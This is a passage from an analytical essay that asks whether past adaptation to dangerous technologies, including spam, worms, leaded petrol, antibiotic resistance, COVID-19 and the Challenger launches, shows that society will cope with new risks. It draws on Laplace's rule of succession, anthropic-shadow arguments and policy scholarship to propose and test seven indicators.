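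Wood and colleagues also think the measures may have cost too much. They estimate that the British response cost more than ten times the £30,000 per year of life saved that the health service usually accepts for a new treatment. Neither timing model can show whether a response is worth its cost. Earlier action might have been cheaper, since the simulation that started all the measures a week earlier also cut full lockdown from 69 days to 35. But Knock and colleagues point out that it might also have led to a larger second wave unless the autumn restrictions came earlier too. Some of the 23,000 deaths might therefore have been postponed until after July 2020 rather than prevented.

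### What the models leave out

The second model keeps $k$ fixed, but defenders often get faster. Knock and colleagues estimate that the share of infected people in England who died fell from 1.00 to 0.79 percent during the first wave, partly because doctors gained experience. Better measurement also helps. In a simulated outbreak in *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions*, cutting the delay in counting cases from 14 days to 2 reduced total cases by 80 percent, with slightly milder restrictions on average. But against a threat that grows exponentially, $k$ would have to keep growing at the same rate just to hold the gap steady. Defenders may manage that for a time if the technology behind the threat also speeds up their own work, such as patching software. They can also slow down, as when hospitals fill up and their staff fall ill.

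Threats don't grow forever. A worm runs out of vulnerable computers, and an epidemic runs out of people to infect. Wood and colleagues stress that this can happen sooner than simple models imply, because the people with the most contacts tend to catch the disease first. If each case initially infects three others, their formula predicts that 88 percent of people will eventually be infected given the modest variation between people that British government modellers assumed, but only 51 percent given a more realistic amount. This may partly explain why Sweden, which never imposed a full lockdown, had fewer than 6,000 deaths in its first wave, although an Imperial College model had projected about 35,000. But a threat can level off far above what people will tolerate. If half of England had caught the virus and 1 percent of them had died, there would have been nearly 300,000 deaths.

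Advance preparation matters in both models. In the first, it shortens the lag, since a government that already has tests, plans and the legal power to act can skip part of the delay. In the second, a head start only delays the problem. If the bank had begun with no open frauds instead of 20, it would still have passed its limit of 30, but after about twelve weeks instead of six. To change where the gap settles, the bank would have to raise $k$ permanently, for instance by hiring a larger fraud team. Delay is still useful if a better response is on the way, as vaccines were in 2020.

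## How much does a record of past adaptation prove?

Spam and the early computer worms support the "we've adapted before" argument, while leaded petrol and antibiotic resistance count against it. But even if society had brought 20 dangerous technologies under control in a row, each before the damage became irreparable, that record would prove less about the next technology than people tend to assume.

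### Twenty successes in a row

In the eighteenth century the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace derived a formula for this kind of inference, now known as the rule of succession. It gives every case the same chance of failure, $p$, and assumes that we start with no idea what $p$ is, so that all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely. A run of $n$ successes has probability $(1-p)^n$. Long runs are much more likely if $p$ is small, so seeing one shifts our belief towards small values. The chance that the next case fails is the average of $p$ after this shift:

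$$\frac{\int_0^1 p\,(1-p)^n\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp} = \frac{1}{n+2}$$

After $n = 20$ successes, the chance that the next case fails is 1/22, or about 4.5 percent. By the same reasoning, the chance that the next $m$ cases all succeed is $(n+1)/(n+m+1)$. The chance of another 20 successes without a failure is therefore 21/41, barely better than even.

The answer depends partly on the starting assumption. A common alternative starts with more weight on values of $p$ near 0 and 1, and puts the chance of failure after 20 successes at 2.4 percent. Someone who already had good reason to think that societies cope well would get an even lower figure. Laplace applied the rule to 5,000 years of sunrises and got odds of about 1.8 million to one that the sun would rise the next day, but he added that anyone who understands why it rises should be far more confident. Similarly, knowing how people brought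 spam under control, and whether the same process could work again, is more useful than adding spam to a list of successes.

The rule also assumes that the next case is the same kind of case as the earlier ones. A bridge that has carried 20 cars will probably carry another car, but we can't infer that it will carry a 40-tonne lorry. The category "technologies that alarmed people" includes the first computers and Google Glass, while "technologies that could kill millions of people within weeks" would have very few members. If it had two, and both had gone well, the rule would put the chance that the third fails at one in four.

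Laplace's formula doesn't specify which pool of past cases to use. A defender of the argument can fairly object that critics could make any technology unique by describing it in enough detail, and then no record would ever be evidence. A difference between the old cases and the new one should therefore matter only if it affects whether adaptation works. A threat's doubling time matters, for example, because a response that was fast enough for one threat may be far too slow for one that doubles more quickly.

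### When failure would be catastrophic

A 4.5 percent chance of failure can be trivial or intolerable, depending on what a failure would cost. Suppose that it would cause a loss $L$, and that a precaution costs $c$ and lowers the chance of failure by $d$. On average, the precaution pays for itself if

$$d \times L > c$$

The "we've adapted before" argument moves from the claim that society will absorb a threat to the claim that the threat calls for no extraordinary action. If the first claim is only very probable, the second doesn't follow. For example, a precaution that costs $1 billion and lowers the chance of failure from 4.5 to 3.5 percent is worth buying if a failure would cost more than $100 billion, even though society had a 95.5 percent chance of coping without it.

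This reasoning leads to extreme conclusions if $L$ has no upper limit, because even a minute chance of disaster then outweighs everything else. In the puzzle called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. However little you believe him, a large enough promise would make it worth handing over the wallet. In *Exceeding expectations*, Tarsney similarly argues that maximising expected value is plausible in many ordinary decisions but less so when the risk is extreme and very improbable.

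*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) argues that leading estimates of the value of preventing human extinction are much too high. One mistake is ignoring background risk, meaning the other dangers humanity would still face. For example, if humanity had a 20 percent chance of dying out each century, it would survive four more centuries on average. Removing all of this century's risk would raise that to five, a gain of one century rather than millions of years.

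Both are good objections to arguments that rely on tiny probabilities or on the vast number of people who might live in the distant future. But they do little to weaken the case for acting on a risk of a few percent to the roughly 8 billion people alive today.

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom went further and argued that trial and error cannot work for existential risks, which he defined as those that would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. People learned to handle car accidents, epidemics, industrial disasters and even wars by going through them many times, seeing what happened, limiting the damage and doing better the next time. Because an existential disaster would leave no chance to try again, people would have to anticipate it and pay to prevent it without ever having seen an example.

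Bostrom gave two further reasons not to rely on habits formed by smaller disasters. People may find it hard to take a danger seriously if nothing like it has happened before, so their fear probably doesn't match the size of the threat. The whole world also benefits when one country reduces such a risk, so each country has an incentive to leave the expense to others.

Bostrom's argument leaves room for learning from smaller events of the same kind. He notes that small meteor impacts help astronomers estimate the danger from large ones. Burton, in *Thinking with Whitehead about Existential Risk*, criticises the firm line this literature draws between disasters humanity could survive and those it could not. Burton worries that this division encourages people to picture a catastrophe as a single event that either happens or doesn't, and to neglect the process leading up to it, where they might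 still intervene. This is a fair point about disasters that build up in stages, provided somebody can see the early stages and has time to act on them.

Bostrom's argument also applies only to existential risks, and it cannot establish that a given technology poses one. He ranked possible sudden extinctions in rough order of probability and put the deliberate misuse of self-replicating nanotechnology first. Nobody has built such machines in the 24 years since. He offered the ranking only as a basis for discussion, so this doesn't refute him, but it shows how hard it is to foresee dangers without any experience of them.

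### Disasters that leave no observers

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that the historical record makes the world look safer than it is, because some disasters would leave nobody alive to record them. They call the unobservable part of history the anthropic shadow.

In a version of Ćirković and colleagues' main example, each of 1,000 planets like Earth has a 50 percent chance of an enormous volcanic eruption over some long period, and intelligent life survives an eruption only one time in ten. About 500 planets have no eruption, and on about 50 more, intelligent life survives one. Of the 550 planets where anyone is left to study geology, only one in eleven has had an eruption. Observers who relied on that frequency would put the danger at 9 percent instead of 50 percent, too low by a factor of 5.5. That factor grows without limit as eruptions become deadlier,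 and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history can give us no confidence at all about events that would certainly kill everyone.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this fails to count life's survival as evidence. Suppose one planet has been through eleven such periods with a single eruption, and compare the hypothesis that the chance of an eruption in each period is one-half with the hypothesis that it is one-eleventh.

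- If the chance were one-half, life would have had only about a 0.14 percent chance of lasting through all eleven periods. If it were one-eleventh, the chance would have been 39 percent. Survival alone therefore favours the lower figure by a factor of about 280.
- Among planets where life survived, a history with exactly one eruption is about four times as likely if the chance is one-half. This is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe.
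- Taken together, the evidence favours one-eleventh, the frequency that observers actually see, by a factor of about 70.

Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth. Her existence doesn't depend on whether Earth's volcanoes erupt, so she has no reason to correct her estimate for an anthropic shadow. An Earthling who knows the same facts should reach the same estimate. He could not have observed a fatal eruption, but his estimate should depend only on the evidence he has. Crisford (2022), in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, likewise concludes that the naive approach to estimating such risks is probably fine, and argues that the supposed bias depends on which observers we choose to count.

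In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) tried to avoid the problem when estimating how often events such as a collapse of the vacuum destroy planets. They relied on Earth's rather late formation compared with other habitable planets, rather than on its survival. If such catastrophes were common, observers should expect to live on a planet that formed early. Tegmark and Bostrom concluded that such a catastrophe happens less than once in a billion years.

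Thomas seems to have the better argument, at least for natural disasters whose probability has stayed the same for a very long time. But this gives little support to the "we've adapted before" argument. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses the roughly 200,000 years that our species has existed to show that natural extinction risk is low. Surviving that long is about a million times more likely if the risk is one in 100 million per year than if it is one in 14,000. The paper leaves out risks that people create, because a record from the Stone Age contains no information about them.

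The record for dangerous technologies is much shorter. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. If we count each of those years without a nuclear war as a success, Laplace's rule gives a chance of about 1.2 percent that one breaks out next year. This calculation counts 1962 and 1983 the same as any other successful year, despite their near misses.

### When the second flood is worse than the first

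Floods and droughts return to the same places, so researchers can check how well people learned from the last one. Kreibich, Van Loon and colleagues (2022), in *The challenge of unprecedented floods and droughts in risk management*, compared 45 pairs of events, 26 of floods and 19 of droughts, with each pair striking the same area an average of 16 years apart. Experts scored how the second event differed from the first in its impact (deaths, damage and disruption) and in three causes of that impact: the hazard (such as the amount of rain), the number of people and buildings in its way, and how vulnerable they were.

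People usually did learn. They had become less vulnerable in 80 percent of the pairs and managed the risk better in 71 percent. In the Piura region of Peru, forecasters began issuing warnings months ahead, and charities ran evacuation exercises. A flood there killed 366 people in 1998, and a slightly smaller one killed 159 in 2017, even though more people lived in the area.

The picture changes when we sort the pairs by how much worse the second event was.

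| Hazard of the second event | Pairs | Impact fell | Impact unchanged | Impact rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same or lower | 27 | 18 | 7 | 2 |
| Somewhat higher | 11 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Much higher | 7 | 0 | 1 | 6 |

In Malmö, Sweden, a cloudburst expected about once in 24 years caused 6 million euros of damage. In 2014, one expected about once in 135 years overwhelmed the city's sewers, flooded basements and caused 66 million euros of damage. Cape Town added a dam to its water supply after a two-year drought, but the next drought lasted four years and nearly emptied its reserves.

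Kreibich and colleagues give two explanations. Levees, sewers and reservoirs work only up to a design limit. People usually prepare after a disaster, so they prepare for something like the one they remember. Protection can also encourage people to take more risk, as when families build houses on a flood plain because a levee protects it.

Only two cases had a lower impact despite a higher hazard. One is Barcelona, where a storm caused 33.6 million euros of damage in 1995 and another caused 3.5 million in 2018. In between, the city invested about 136 million euros in construction alone and installed a system that monitors rain and water levels and controls the sewers in real time. The other is the Danube in Germany and Austria. The peak flow at one gauge was 31 percent higher in 2013 than in 2002, but damage fell from 4 billion to 2.3 billion euros. Deaths fell from nine to five, according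 to Kreibich's supplementary tables. Governments had spent about 3.6 billion euros on flood protection, tightened building codes and improved warnings across borders.

In both cases the hazard was only somewhat higher than before, so neither shows that people can cope with something far outside their experience. Barcelona may not have faced a harder test at all, since the rain in 2018 fell over 21 hours instead of four. Still, both cases show that people can stay ahead of a growing hazard if they spend heavily and prepare early.

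Only seven of the study's pairs involved a much worse second event, and the scores rely partly on expert judgement. A higher impact also doesn't mean that the precautions were useless, because the second event might have been even worse without them. Still, the findings support the worry about pools, since experience helped most when the next event resembled the last one and was much less reliable when the next event was far worse.

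### Do repeated shocks make societies stronger?

Archaeological evidence is more encouraging. Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, collected radiocarbon dates from archaeological sites in 16 regions, covering 30,000 years. They used the number of dated finds from each period as a rough index of population and identified 154 downturns, in which the index fell well below its expected growth. For each downturn, they measured "resistance" (how small the drop was) and "resilience" (how far the population had recovered by the end).

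Populations that scored higher for frequency of downturns tended to have smaller drops and better recoveries. Farming and herding societies had downturns more often than most others. Riris and colleagues suggest that populations learned from repeated shocks, perhaps by passing on knowledge of the land or by investing in infrastructure, but they call this speculation.

A defender of the "we've adapted before" argument might use this as evidence that past shocks prepare a society for later ones. There are several reasons to be careful:

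- **The sample contains survivors.** Riris and colleagues left out regions with no reported downturns, and they describe the benefit as one for "survivor populations". People whose settlements vanished for good contribute little to a measure of recovery.
- **Recovery was slow.** The median downturn lasted 98 years, so many of the people who lived through the worst of one never saw its end.
- **The measure of frequency may create part of the result.** According to the methods section, it divides a downturn's place in the region's sequence by that downturn's own length. The tenth downturn in a region would score ten times as high if it lasted 50 years as it would if it lasted 500. Short downturns may be shallow simply because they are short.

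In *Recovery and resilience of tropical forests after disturbance*, Cole, Bhagwat and Willis (2014) report that forests recovered faster where disturbances had been more frequent. But they note that the disturbances people cause today are often very unlike the ones forests evolved with, and that studies of modern damage have found the opposite pattern. The result may not hold for animals and plants in general either. In 2023, Cant and colleagues reported that recent exposure to a variable environment did not determine how resilient natural populations were.

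It is unclear how much this can teach us about technology. Pausas and Leverkus (2023) treat natural hazards, wars and nuclear accidents as disturbances to society, and compare them by frequency, severity and extent. This is useful for some purposes, since a hospital with backup power and spare beds can cope better with either an earthquake or a cyberattack. Malmö's sewers failed because their designers had planned for a smaller event, and a computer network or a bank's fraud department can fail for the same reason.

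Adapting to a new technology may be harder than adapting to floods. Spammers looked for ways around filters, whereas floods don't change in response to levees. Engineers can use a century of measurements to estimate how often a river will flood, but a new technology has no such history. Most floods are local, so neighbouring regions can send help, while a widely used technology can fail in many countries at once. On the other hand, people can redesign a product or stop making it, which they cannot do with the weather. The evidence from natural hazards therefore gives good reason for a general warning about events beyond past experience, but it does little to show how likely society is to cope with a particular invention.

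### How many alarms were false?

Defenders of the argument often rely on a different record, of warnings that came to nothing. In 2013 Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner reviewed this record in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in a European Environment Agency report. They collected 88 cases in which critics had alleged that governments regulated a nonexistent danger, and examined the evidence for each.

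They accepted only four of the 88. In 1976 the American government vaccinated over 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never arrived, and the vaccine caused a rare paralysing illness in some of them. In 1977 regulators proposed to ban the sweetener saccharin because it gave rats bladder cancer, but later research found that the mechanism did not apply to humans. The other two were restrictions on irradiated food and measures against a maize fungus. The fungus had ruined much of the American crop in 1970, and people wrongly expected it to return in force the next year.

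Hansen and Tickner put most of the remaining cases into four groups. In the first, the danger was real. In the second, the scientific evidence was still unsettled. In the third, people had raised an alarm but no government had regulated anything. In the fourth, regulation had reduced a real risk while increasing another, which is a different mistake from a false alarm. They concluded that false alarms are rare compared with real dangers that governments ignored, and that fear of them is no reason to avoid precaution.

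This conclusion goes further than the evidence. Hansen and Tickner started from a list of cases that critics had complained about, which is not a fair sample of all alarms, so four out of 88 is not the rate at which warnings prove false. They also did not count an alarm as false if it was empty and governments rightly ignored it, but this is the kind of case that matters for the "we've adapted before" argument. They put disputed cases in a separate group, which also keeps the number of false alarms low, and some of those cases may stay there forever because few scientists keep studying a product after it is banned. A danger can also be real but too small to justify the cost of regulating it.

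The review is more convincing as a check on the critics. Many items on a long list of scares that came to nothing may turn out to be real dangers, open questions or dangers that people worked to prevent. The Y2K computer scare, for example, ended quietly after years of expensive repairs. Neither side has a reliable count of how often alarms are false. Even a reliable count would not settle what to do, since people sensibly keep smoke alarms even though burnt toast causes most of the alerts.

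### Learning the wrong lesson from luck

Even a good record is of little use if people misread it. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested how people judge near misses. They asked students, NASA staff and contractors to assess a fictional manager in charge of an unmanned spacecraft. Under time pressure, the manager had skipped an investigation of a possible design flaw. Everyone read the same account of his decisions, with one of three endings. In one, the mission went well. In another, the flaw caused a problem, and the spacecraft survived only because it happened to be well aligned with the sun. In the third, the alignment was unlucky and the spacecraft was lost.

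Participants judged the manager about as favourably after the lucky escape as after the trouble-free mission, and much more harshly after the loss, even though his decisions were identical in all three versions. An organisation that reacts the same way will promote managers for being lucky and miss the chance to fix the flaw.

In another experiment, participants controlled a rover on Mars and decided whether to drive through a dust storm or wait. All of them learned that driving through a severe storm carried a 40 percent chance of wrecking the wheels. Some also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged. About three quarters of that group chose to drive on, compared with about one in eight of the others. The near misses made the same 40 percent risk feel less dangerous. They should have changed participants' judgment very little, because a rover facing that risk in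 each storm would get through three in a row by luck about 22 percent of the time.

Near misses can make people more complacent or more careful, depending on how they are described. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, found that people took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more care when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The pattern appeared in decisions about hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling. These decisions were hypothetical, so the size of the effect in real organisations is uncertain, but there is at least one well-documented case.

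The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked past rubber seals, called O-rings, in a joint of one of the solid-fuel boosters. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident and wrote an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*. He found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

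The shuttle had flown 24 times before the accident without losing a crew, and Laplace's rule would have put the chance of disaster on the next flight at 1 in 26. That figure is crude, but it shows how little 24 safe flights could prove. If the true risk had been 1 in 100, there would still have been a 79 percent chance of 24 safe flights in a row. Feynman had better evidence from other solid-fuel rockets, which had failed on 121 of nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 24. He thought 1 in 50 was a reasonable figure for mature rockets, and that special care in selecting and inspecting parts might bring it below 1 in 100. The shuttle programme eventually lost two of its 135 flights.

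Some of the 24 successes were also near misses. On several flights, hot gas had eroded the O-rings or leaked past them. Because the shuttle had returned safely each time, managers came to accept the damage. In one case the gas had burned a third of the way through a ring, and they called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that if a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through under a load the bridge was built to carry, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all. The O-rings were not supposed to erode either. He compared the managers' reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort before the second.

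The Challenger launch was also outside the range of earlier experience. The coldest previous launch had been at 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 degrees Celsius), and it was about 36 (2 degrees Celsius) on the morning of the accident. The booster manufacturer's engineers advised against launching because cold rubber O-rings seal a joint more slowly, but they could not prove that the launch would fail. The commission later found that only 4 of the 21 launches at 61 degrees or above had shown heat damage to the O-rings, while every launch below that temperature had. Seventeen years later, NASA lost the shuttle Columbia after a piece of insulating foam struck its wing. Foam had broken off on many earlier flights that returned safely.

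## Which conditions separated the successes from the failures?

NASA's managers could count 24 safe shuttle flights, but they could not tell from that count why the shuttle had come back each time. Counting the technologies that society has survived likewise does not show why it survived them. Well before AI became an issue, scholars of government and technology had tried to work out when a society can safely learn from its mistakes, and their answers are more useful than a count.

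### When small steps are enough

In 1964 the Israeli political scientist Yehezkel Dror answered Lindblom's case for making policy in small steps, in an essay that Aguilar Villanueva (1992) reprinted in *La hechura de las políticas*, a Spanish-language anthology. Dror agreed that Lindblom had described real officials far better than the textbooks did, but he thought small steps were enough only if three conditions all held. Present policies must already satisfy officials and the people affected, because otherwise slight improvements won't be enough. The problem must stay much the same, and so must the means of dealing with it. Military technology often changes too much to meet the last condition, so generals who adjust their plans a little at a time end up prepared for the previous war.

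Dror also distrusted Lindblom's test of a good policy, which was that the interested parties could agree on it. Agreement is some evidence that a policy is good if everyone has seen how similar policies turned out, but people without that experience can agree on a disastrous one. A fair example is the American commanders who assured one another in 1945 that a defence against the atomic bomb would be found.

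In 1967, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni compared policymaking to watching the weather by satellite. He thought small steps worked best when the situation was stable and the original course had been right. An official who follows Lindblom's step-by-step approach looks closely at the places where storms have formed before, and misses a hurricane that forms somewhere new. Etzioni wanted two cameras, one to scan the whole sky in little detail and the other to zoom in on anything unusual.

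Robert Goodin and Ilmar Waldner went further in *Thinking Big, Thinking Small, and Not Thinking at All* (1979), which is also in Aguilar Villanueva's anthology. Their main target was an official who makes a small change, looks at the results and does more of whatever seemed to work, without any theory of why it worked. Two kinds of harm defeat this official:

- **Threshold effects.** The atmosphere can clear itself of a certain amount of pollution, but beyond some point it cannot. Every small increase looks harmless until the one that crosses the line.
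- **Delayed effects.** If a programme's benefits appear at once and its damage takes a century, officials will expand it for a hundred years before the first bad news. Even if they stop it that day, a century of damage is still on the way.

Thalidomide and the synthetic hormone DES caused delayed harm. Regulators approved both drugs when the women who took them seemed well, but the damage appeared later in their children. The United States avoided most of the thalidomide disaster because its regulators took longer to review the drug.

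Going slowly does not always work, however, because without a theory nobody knows how long to wait before judging the results. When Concorde's makers wanted to land it in America, the transport secretary proposed a 16-month trial to judge the noise. Goodin and Waldner cite evidence that people tolerate aircraft noise less the longer they live with it, so a short trial could have missed the worst of the problem. Judging too early can also miss benefits. Congress would have cancelled the moon programme after the first year if it had looked only at each year's results, because no one had yet walked on the moon.

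### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the problem of delay as a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes him as saying that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is plain, people have built factories, careers and habits around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Leaded petrol followed this course closely. In 1921 a few engineers could have picked alcohol instead, but by the 1970s regulators had to deal with an entire car fleet.

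Collingridge thought control was still possible despite the dilemma. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), complain that later writers cite the dilemma but neglect his remedies. Collingridge advised societies to choose technologies they could still correct, to keep alternatives available, and to prefer many small units to a few huge ones, so that no single mistake would do great damage.

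Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law, thinks the record is better than the dilemma suggests. In *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016), he separates what people know about a risk from their power to act on it, and finds that success is possible if at least one of the two is strong.

| Kind of risk | Parson's examples | Why control was easier or harder |
|---|---|---|
| New technology, familiar way of doing harm | Exhaust and waste from new products | People already know what the pollutant does |
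| Complex systems with precaution built in | Nuclear power, airliners | A few skilled operators use several layers of protection |
| Dangerous scientific research | Recombinant DNA, particle colliders | A small community depends on public money and can pause |
| Newly discovered way of doing harm | Smog, DDT in wildlife, ozone loss | Products are in wide use before anyone suspects them |
| Harm that depends on how people use the technology | Smartphones, climate engineering | Regulators would have to control behaviour |
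| Vaguely defined technologies | Nanotechnology, artificial intelligence | People argue about a label that covers very different risks |

The most useful distinction here is between familiar and newly discovered harms. An entirely new technology can do damage through smoke or heat, which engineers have measured for a century, while an old and trusted product can turn out to do harm in a way nobody had imagined. Parson is also careful about the word "success", because regulators typically let millions of dirty cars onto the road and clean them up afterwards, which works only if the environment can tolerate the delay.

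### Why had no catastrophe happened?

Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse expected to find that America had botched the control of dangerous technology. In *Averting Catastrophe* (1988), they instead asked why risky civilian technologies had produced no catastrophe in the United States despite several close calls. They studied toxic chemicals, nuclear power, recombinant DNA, the ozone layer and the greenhouse effect. Possible explanations included luck and harm that had yet to appear, but they concluded that regulators had also acted more sensibly than almost anyone gave them credit for.

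Pesticides were the most surprising case. Trial and error worked, although slowly. Beekeepers in the 1870s noticed that sprayed orchards killed their bees. Entomologists tested this by enclosing a tree and its bees in a net and spraying it, and by the 1890s farm advisers were telling growers to wait until the blossom was over. In 1925 Britain threatened to ban American fruit because of arsenic on the apples, and exporters began to limit the arsenic. But persuasive evidence against DDT took about 25 years to build up, and arsenic from old sprays still ruined rice crops in parts of the Mississippi Valley decades later.

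Morone and Woodhouse concluded from cases like these that ordinary trial and error requires mistakes to be bearable and feedback about them to be clear and fairly prompt. If either condition is missing, they advise changing the problem until trial and error becomes safe, for example by putting a reactor inside a containment building or running a dangerous experiment on a small scale first. If feedback comes too late, people can try several approaches at once, as the Manhattan Project did with methods of enriching uranium.

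The good record reported in *Averting Catastrophe* omits some serious harms. The book leaves out weapons and countries other than the United States, so it doesn't count the 1984 leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed several thousand people. Leaded petrol isn't among its five cases either, though it was lowering American children's IQs throughout the years the book covers. Slow, scattered harm rarely looks like a catastrophe while it is happening. The book's outlook is worst for the greenhouse effect, which no country had done more than research, and that outlook has largely proved right.

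### The case for making mistakes

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley who encouraged Morone and Woodhouse in their work, thought most writers in this literature worried about the wrong thing. In *Searching for Safety* (1988) he attacked the demand for what he called "trial without error". He argued that if people must know how something will turn out before they try it, they can't try anything new, and the dangers they already live with continue. In his view, safety comes from long experience of small failures. A society that avoids them loses practice at coping, and a rule that suppresses one risk often moves it to people who are less used to it.

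Comparing nuclear power with coal gives this argument some support. Parson cites estimates that the Chernobyl accident killed about 35 people soon afterwards and would kill some 4,000 more through cancer, while pollution from American coal plants killed 13,200 people in 2010 alone. He imagines replacing those plants with Soviet reactors run by Soviet operators, and concludes that America could suffer three Chernobyls a year and still save thousands of lives. The 2010 figure implies a saving of only about 1,100 lives, and the comparison leaves out the land that people had to abandon. Even so, a country does not make itself safer by rejecting nuclear power because of its accidents and burning coal instead.

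Wildavsky did allow for precaution where people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. His argument is weakest against a danger that is hard to predict and could do irreparable damage the first time, because experience with small failures may not prepare anyone for it. For other dangers, he is right that caution also harms people and that those people are hard to see, such as patients who would have lived if a drug had arrived three years earlier.

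### Seven indicators

These arguments and the earlier cases suggest seven things to check before relying on adaptation. "First hit" means the harm a threat does before anyone has a fair chance to respond.

1. **The first hit is repairable.** List what the first serious incident would destroy. People must be able to restore or replace nearly all of it, and deaths must stay within the level society knowingly accepts.
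2. **People see the harm soon and trace it to its cause.** They must do so while it is still cheap to change or withdraw the technology. Check who is measuring, and whether that person's employer would lose money from a bad result.
3. **The response is faster than the threat.** Compare the response lag with the doubling time. The harm must still be tolerable when the response takes hold.
4. **A workable defence exists.** Somebody must have shown under realistic conditions that a measure brings harm down to a tolerated level, at a price people will pay. A safer substitute counts.
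5. **Capable actors hold the control points.** A few organisations must be able to protect most of the people at risk, and must have a reason to do it.
6. **The new case resembles the old ones.** Compare its speed, its size and the way it does harm with threats that society has already handled. Ignore what people call the technology.
7. **The means of response survive the hit.** The people, tools and institutions that the response needs must still work afterwards, and using the defence must not wear it out.

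The requirements that mistakes be bearable and that news of them arrive promptly come from Morone and Woodhouse. The questions about defence and resemblance draw on Dror's condition that means and problems stay constant, and the question about control points draws on Parson's idea of control. The last indicator comes from the cases themselves, because antibiotics become less effective with use.

### The six cases

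| | Spam | Worms | Atomic bomb | Leaded petrol | Antibiotic resistance | COVID-19, first wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hit repairable | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | No |
| Harm seen and traced soon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| Response faster than threat | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
| Workable defence | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Capable actors at control points | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
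| Resembles earlier cases | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Means of response survive | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No | Partly |

Someone else might reasonably change several of the "partly" scores, so here are the reasons for them:

- **Spam.** Filters could change within hours, but spam still outnumbered real mail for about twelve years. Junk post was a precedent, though the price of a stamp had kept it in check.
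- **Worms.** Slammer outran any human response, but between outbreaks Microsoft had time to turn on firewalls and automatic updates. Sites that unplugged themselves during the Morris outbreak also lost the news of how to fix it.
- **Atomic bomb.** Deterrence and treaties may have prevented a war, but nobody can test them as one tests a filter. A few governments control the weapons, and the same governments are the ones who might use them.
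- **Leaded petrol.** A handful of companies could have stopped selling it at any time, and for half a century their profits gave them a reason not to. Doctors knew what lead did to factory workers, but not what small amounts did to a whole population.
- **Antibiotic resistance.** For years a doctor could simply switch to another drug, and new drugs kept pace until about the 1970s. A laboratory can identify a resistant strain within days, but can seldom trace it to a particular prescription or farm. Hygiene and vaccines prevent many infections without restoring the drugs that have failed.
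- **COVID-19.** Scientists identified the virus within weeks, though most infections stayed hidden for at least nine days. Distancing slowed it at enormous cost, and vaccines came after the first wave. Governments could order people to stay at home, but millions of households had to go along with it. Britain had planned for a pandemic, mainly of influenza. Its hospitals kept working, with many of their staff off sick.

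Only the rows on a repairable first hit and on control points cleanly separate the two successes from the other four cases. None of the other conditions was enough alone. Lead had a good substitute from the start, everyone saw what the atomic bomb did on the first day, and each drug failed in much the same way as the one before it, yet none of these three cases was a success.

The row about repair is somewhat suspect because the test of success already rules out irreparable harm, so cases where the first hit is repairable are more likely to count as successes by definition. The indicator is still useful because people can check it before they know the outcome.

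Two of the seven rows cleanly separate the successes from the failures. Random scoring would rarely produce that pattern, but hindsight easily could, because the scorers knew how each case ended. A doctor in 1960, when methicillin had just arrived, would have written "yes" for antibiotics in the rows about speed and defence. In 1925 Kehoe would have scored leaded petrol well on prompt news of harm, because poisoned workers fell ill within days.

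The indicators also overlap. If nobody can see a harm, nobody will respond to it quickly, so leaded petrol is marked down twice for the same problem. Adding up the rows would therefore exaggerate the differences between the cases, and six cases with only two successes are too few to show how much weight each row should have. The table works better as a list of things to look into than as a score.

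### Y2K: mostly prevention

Three other cases give the list a modest test. Y2K is the most independent, because some of the indicators rest on ideas that Morone and Woodhouse, and Parson, drew from ozone and recombinant DNA. To save memory, programmers had long stored years as two digits, so many computers might have read 2000 as 1900. Someone applying the indicators in 1996 would have been fairly hopeful. Engineers understood the fault completely and could find it by setting a test machine's clock forward. Some failures came early. A Michigan grocer sued its supplier in 1997 because its tills crashed when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000. Most organisations could repair their own systems, and the deadline was fixed. The main worries were that everything might fail on the same night and that power or telephone failures would hamper the repairs.

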